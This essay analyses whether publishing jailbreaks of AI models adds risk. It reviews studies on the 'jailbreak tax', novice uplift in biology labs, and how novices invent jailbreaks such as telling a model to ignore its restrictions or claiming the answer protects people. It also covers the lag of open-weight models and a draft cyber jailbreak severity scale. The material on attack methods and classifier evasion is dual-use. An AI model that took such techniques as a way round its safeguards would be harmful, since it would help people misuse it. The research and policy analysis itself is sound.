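It is hard to check whether a model's bomb instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, and then jailbreaking them. They produced the refusals with a system prompt, with further training, or by rewording sums so that they seemed to be about crimes. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that a model loses:

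tax = (*a*₀ − *a*) / *a*₀

Here *a*₀ is the original model's accuracy and *a* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it agrees to answer.

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely across the eight types of attack tested. PAIR, a program that rewrites a prompt until it works, reduced a Llama model's accuracy on school maths by about nine-tenths. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant chatbot barely reduced accuracy. A jailbreak's success rate also didn't reliably predict its tax. Some attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused because of its own safety training, got an answer over 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

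PAIR had been among the most effective jailbreaks in the StrongREJECT tests. The results probably differ because the tests used different kinds of questions. Rewording a word problem can easily remove a detail that the answer depends on, whereas a general explanation can be reworded a lot without losing its meaning. How much accuracy a real attacker loses would then depend on how much precision the task requires.

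Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports a different pattern for newer models. Researchers at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks, including one of Pliny's, to five sets of harmless biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length.

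Keeping the best of ten results lowers the measured tax, which may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study. It does not explain why stronger Claude models lost less, because the researchers used the same method for every model. A better explanation is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the question, and the weaker models often failed to decode it.

Role-play and similar jailbreaks are closer to what hobbyists share, and they had almost stopped reducing models' accuracy. The typical loss was below 10% for every model tested except Haiku 4.5. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 also scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker could get better results by jailbreaking the stronger model, even with some loss of accuracy.

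Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder work. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%. The study covered only Claude models and harmless questions, and most of its jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

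Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute helped develop, got at least 92% of a small set of harmful test requests past the safety classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Most forum users couldn't run such an attack, but they could use its results if somebody posted them. The researchers advise companies not to count on a "jailbreak tax", the loss of ability that a jailbreak can cause, when they argue that a model is safe.

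### Search engines and laboratory work

Accurate answers give little uplift if a search engine would have led to them anyway. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several leading chatbots from mid-2025, while others had only the internet.

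Chatbots more than tripled novices' accuracy, from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates. On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with chatbots scored higher than experts who had only the internet.

The advantage disappeared in one virology task, where people with chatbots scored 0.534 and the others scored 0.582. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, much of the chatbots' value came from finding the right source, though mistakes in running the task make the result less reliable.

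Few of these people seem to have needed a jailbreak, since 89.6% of those with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. A prompt from Reddit would therefore have added almost nothing. But they were answering test questions rather than openly asking for a weapon, and people who were refused may not have mentioned it. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just started protecting with its biology classifiers.

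Answering questions is also much easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of chatbot assistance in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Their tasks represented the main stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, so the trial fairly approximates a jailbreak that does not make the model less capable.

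Of the people with chatbots, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The chatbot group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore suggests that a very large benefit is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

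These results suggest that a jailbreak of a mid-2025 model would have given a novice knowledge but not much laboratory skill. They are weaker evidence about current models, which are far more capable, and they provide little evidence about hacking, where a model can write and run the attack itself and the user doesn't need manual skill.

### Writing one's own jailbreak

Publication matters less if ordinary people can easily write jailbreaks themselves. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't Listen To Me* with 92 paid participants who had all used ChatGPT before. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples, then gave everyone unlimited attempts to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They classed the half who had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 out of 10 or lower as novices, and the other half as experts.

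Of the 46 novices, 39 started by simply asking for the story, and the model refused every time. Telling the model to ignore its restrictions was also common, and it failed too. But some novices went on to invent approaches that worked, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. One approach new to the researchers was to claim that the answer would protect people, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed story.

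Experts did better overall, while some novices never succeeded. Letting people use ChatGPT to help write their prompts made no statistically significant difference. But Yu and colleagues later built a program that revised prompts automatically, and it repaired 729 of 766 failed attempts.

The study therefore supports the view that a determined beginner could often manage without a published prompt, at least in 2023. But the task was unusually easy. When the researchers tried 448 public jailbreaks on three models, the jailbreaks worked best on misinformation. Success rates there ranged from 31% to 40% across different kinds of jailbreak, compared with 4% to 16% for sexually explicit material. Judging a fake news story also takes no expertise, unlike judging a chemical procedure.

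Forty-one of the experts imitated existing jailbreaks, often reusing the same names and phrases. Public prompts may have helped them succeed, or the experts may simply have been better at the task. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because participants were not randomly assigned to see the public prompts.

Publishing a jailbreak changes the share of people who can succeed by *s* − *q*, where *s* is the share who would succeed with the published prompt and *q* is the share who would succeed alone. If *s* is 95% and *q* is 70%, publication adds 25 percentage points. If *q* is only 1%, it adds 94.

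Models with strong safeguards are closer to the second case. The UK's AI Security Institute needed hours of expert work to break some of them in 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's random search had found none. Most forum users could not have done that work themselves, so a published jailbreak would give them nearly all of their ability to break the model for as long as it worked.

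### Open-weight models

Anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so a published jailbreak of a closed model mostly adds convenience for tasks that open-weight models do well. Those tasks include nearly everything people could have gotten from ChatGPT in 2023, such as phishing emails and propaganda, because open-weight models are now well past GPT-3.5. Criticism of the early forums for spreading those abilities is therefore much weaker than it was.

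A public jailbreak still adds to what an attacker can do when it unlocks abilities that only the strongest closed models have. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the lag is shorter for general ability, averaging four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

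An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still score well below the best one. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) compares scores on a general index from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

If we count back from October, GLM-5.3 is roughly level with the closed models of March or April 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so in the autumn open-weight models probably still lacked the hacking abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. If the lag stays the same, they will match those abilities around the turn of the year. The estimate is rough, because a single score can miss the skill an attacker needs, and Anthropic rated Mythos 5 well above its competitors.

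A public jailbreak of the newest closed model thus gives attackers a head start of about half a year in hacking, but only while the jailbreak works, and a patch may end it within days. The closed model can stay attractive for longer because of the cost of running a large open-weight model, which Yu and colleagues estimate needs 100 to 200 gigabytes of graphics memory or more. Criminals have kept paying for jailbroken commercial models.

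### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a full draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it is developing with other companies. There are five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Four scores determine the level:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The top score is for expert-level answers, or for help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Answers that need an expert to sort good from bad score lower.
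- **Breadth** measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack. A prompt that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

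Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level. It can then raise the level, for example if several jailbreaks are more dangerous together, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0.

Because the scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, the same jailbreak can become less severe as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it that month would have been severe if nothing else could find it. The same result today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

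Anthropic applies a similar test when deciding what to block. It wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but it considers finding easier flaws mostly useful to defenders. This is sensible, but it means the boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

The scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the idea but warns that CVSS scores proved a poor basis for deciding what to fix first, because they left out whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and what it exposed. Anthropic's draft has the same gap, so a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot can score the same as one of an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale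 run by the companies whose models it rates. Its author helped found a rival scale at OWASP, a software security organisation, but the objection is still a good one.

### Three cases on the scale

The table applies the scale's published descriptions to three cases. The ratings are illustrative and are not Anthropic's own scores. The third case falls outside hacking, the only subject the scale covers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar scales for other dangerous subjects.

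| | DAN, early 2023 | Amazon's report on Fable 5, June 2026 | Hypothetical universal jailbreak for weapons questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None | None on Anthropic's evidence; more if it works on harder code | High, if the answers would greatly speed up an expert |
| Breadth | High | Low to medium | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | Medium, since some steps were manual | High, if anyone can paste it |
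| Discoverability before publication | Fairly high | Zero, because Amazon reported it privately | Zero, if the finder reports it privately |
| Discoverability after publication | Maximum | Maximum | Maximum |
| Likely result | CJS-0 | CJS-0, or somewhat higher if there is any gain | Serious in private and worse in public |

DAN shows why a jailbreak's popularity is a poor measure of its danger. It would score high on three of the four measures but still rate CJS-0, because ChatGPT in early 2023 could not help a capable attacker do more than existing tools already allowed.

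The rating of the Fable 5 report depends almost entirely on capability gain. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same work implies a score of zero. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the jailbreak apparently yielded information useful for cyberattacks. Both accounts can be right, since information that is useful to an attacker can also be easy to get elsewhere. Under the scale, the specific question for Anthropic and the government to settle in June would have been whether the technique also worked on flaws that other models could not find.

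The scale has a weakness when applied to biological or chemical weapons. It rates ease of weaponisation by the skill with language models that a jailbreak requires, so a prompt that anyone can paste would score high even if the user then failed in the laboratory, as most people in the trial by Hong and colleagues did. A version for weapons would need a separate score for the physical work.

Publication affects discoverability most directly. A post can immediately raise it from zero to the maximum, but doesn't make the model more capable or the exploit broader. Ease of weaponisation may rise later if others refine the prompt or build it into a ready-made bot.

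Publishing a technique that is easy to find barely changes even its discoverability score, because such techniques already score nearly the same as public ones. Walker wrote DAN in about an hour and a half, and others would probably have found something similar soon after. Publication raises the score most for a jailbreak that took experts months to find. Each level on the scale is several times more serious than the last, so the same rise in discoverability adds far more risk when the other scores are already high.
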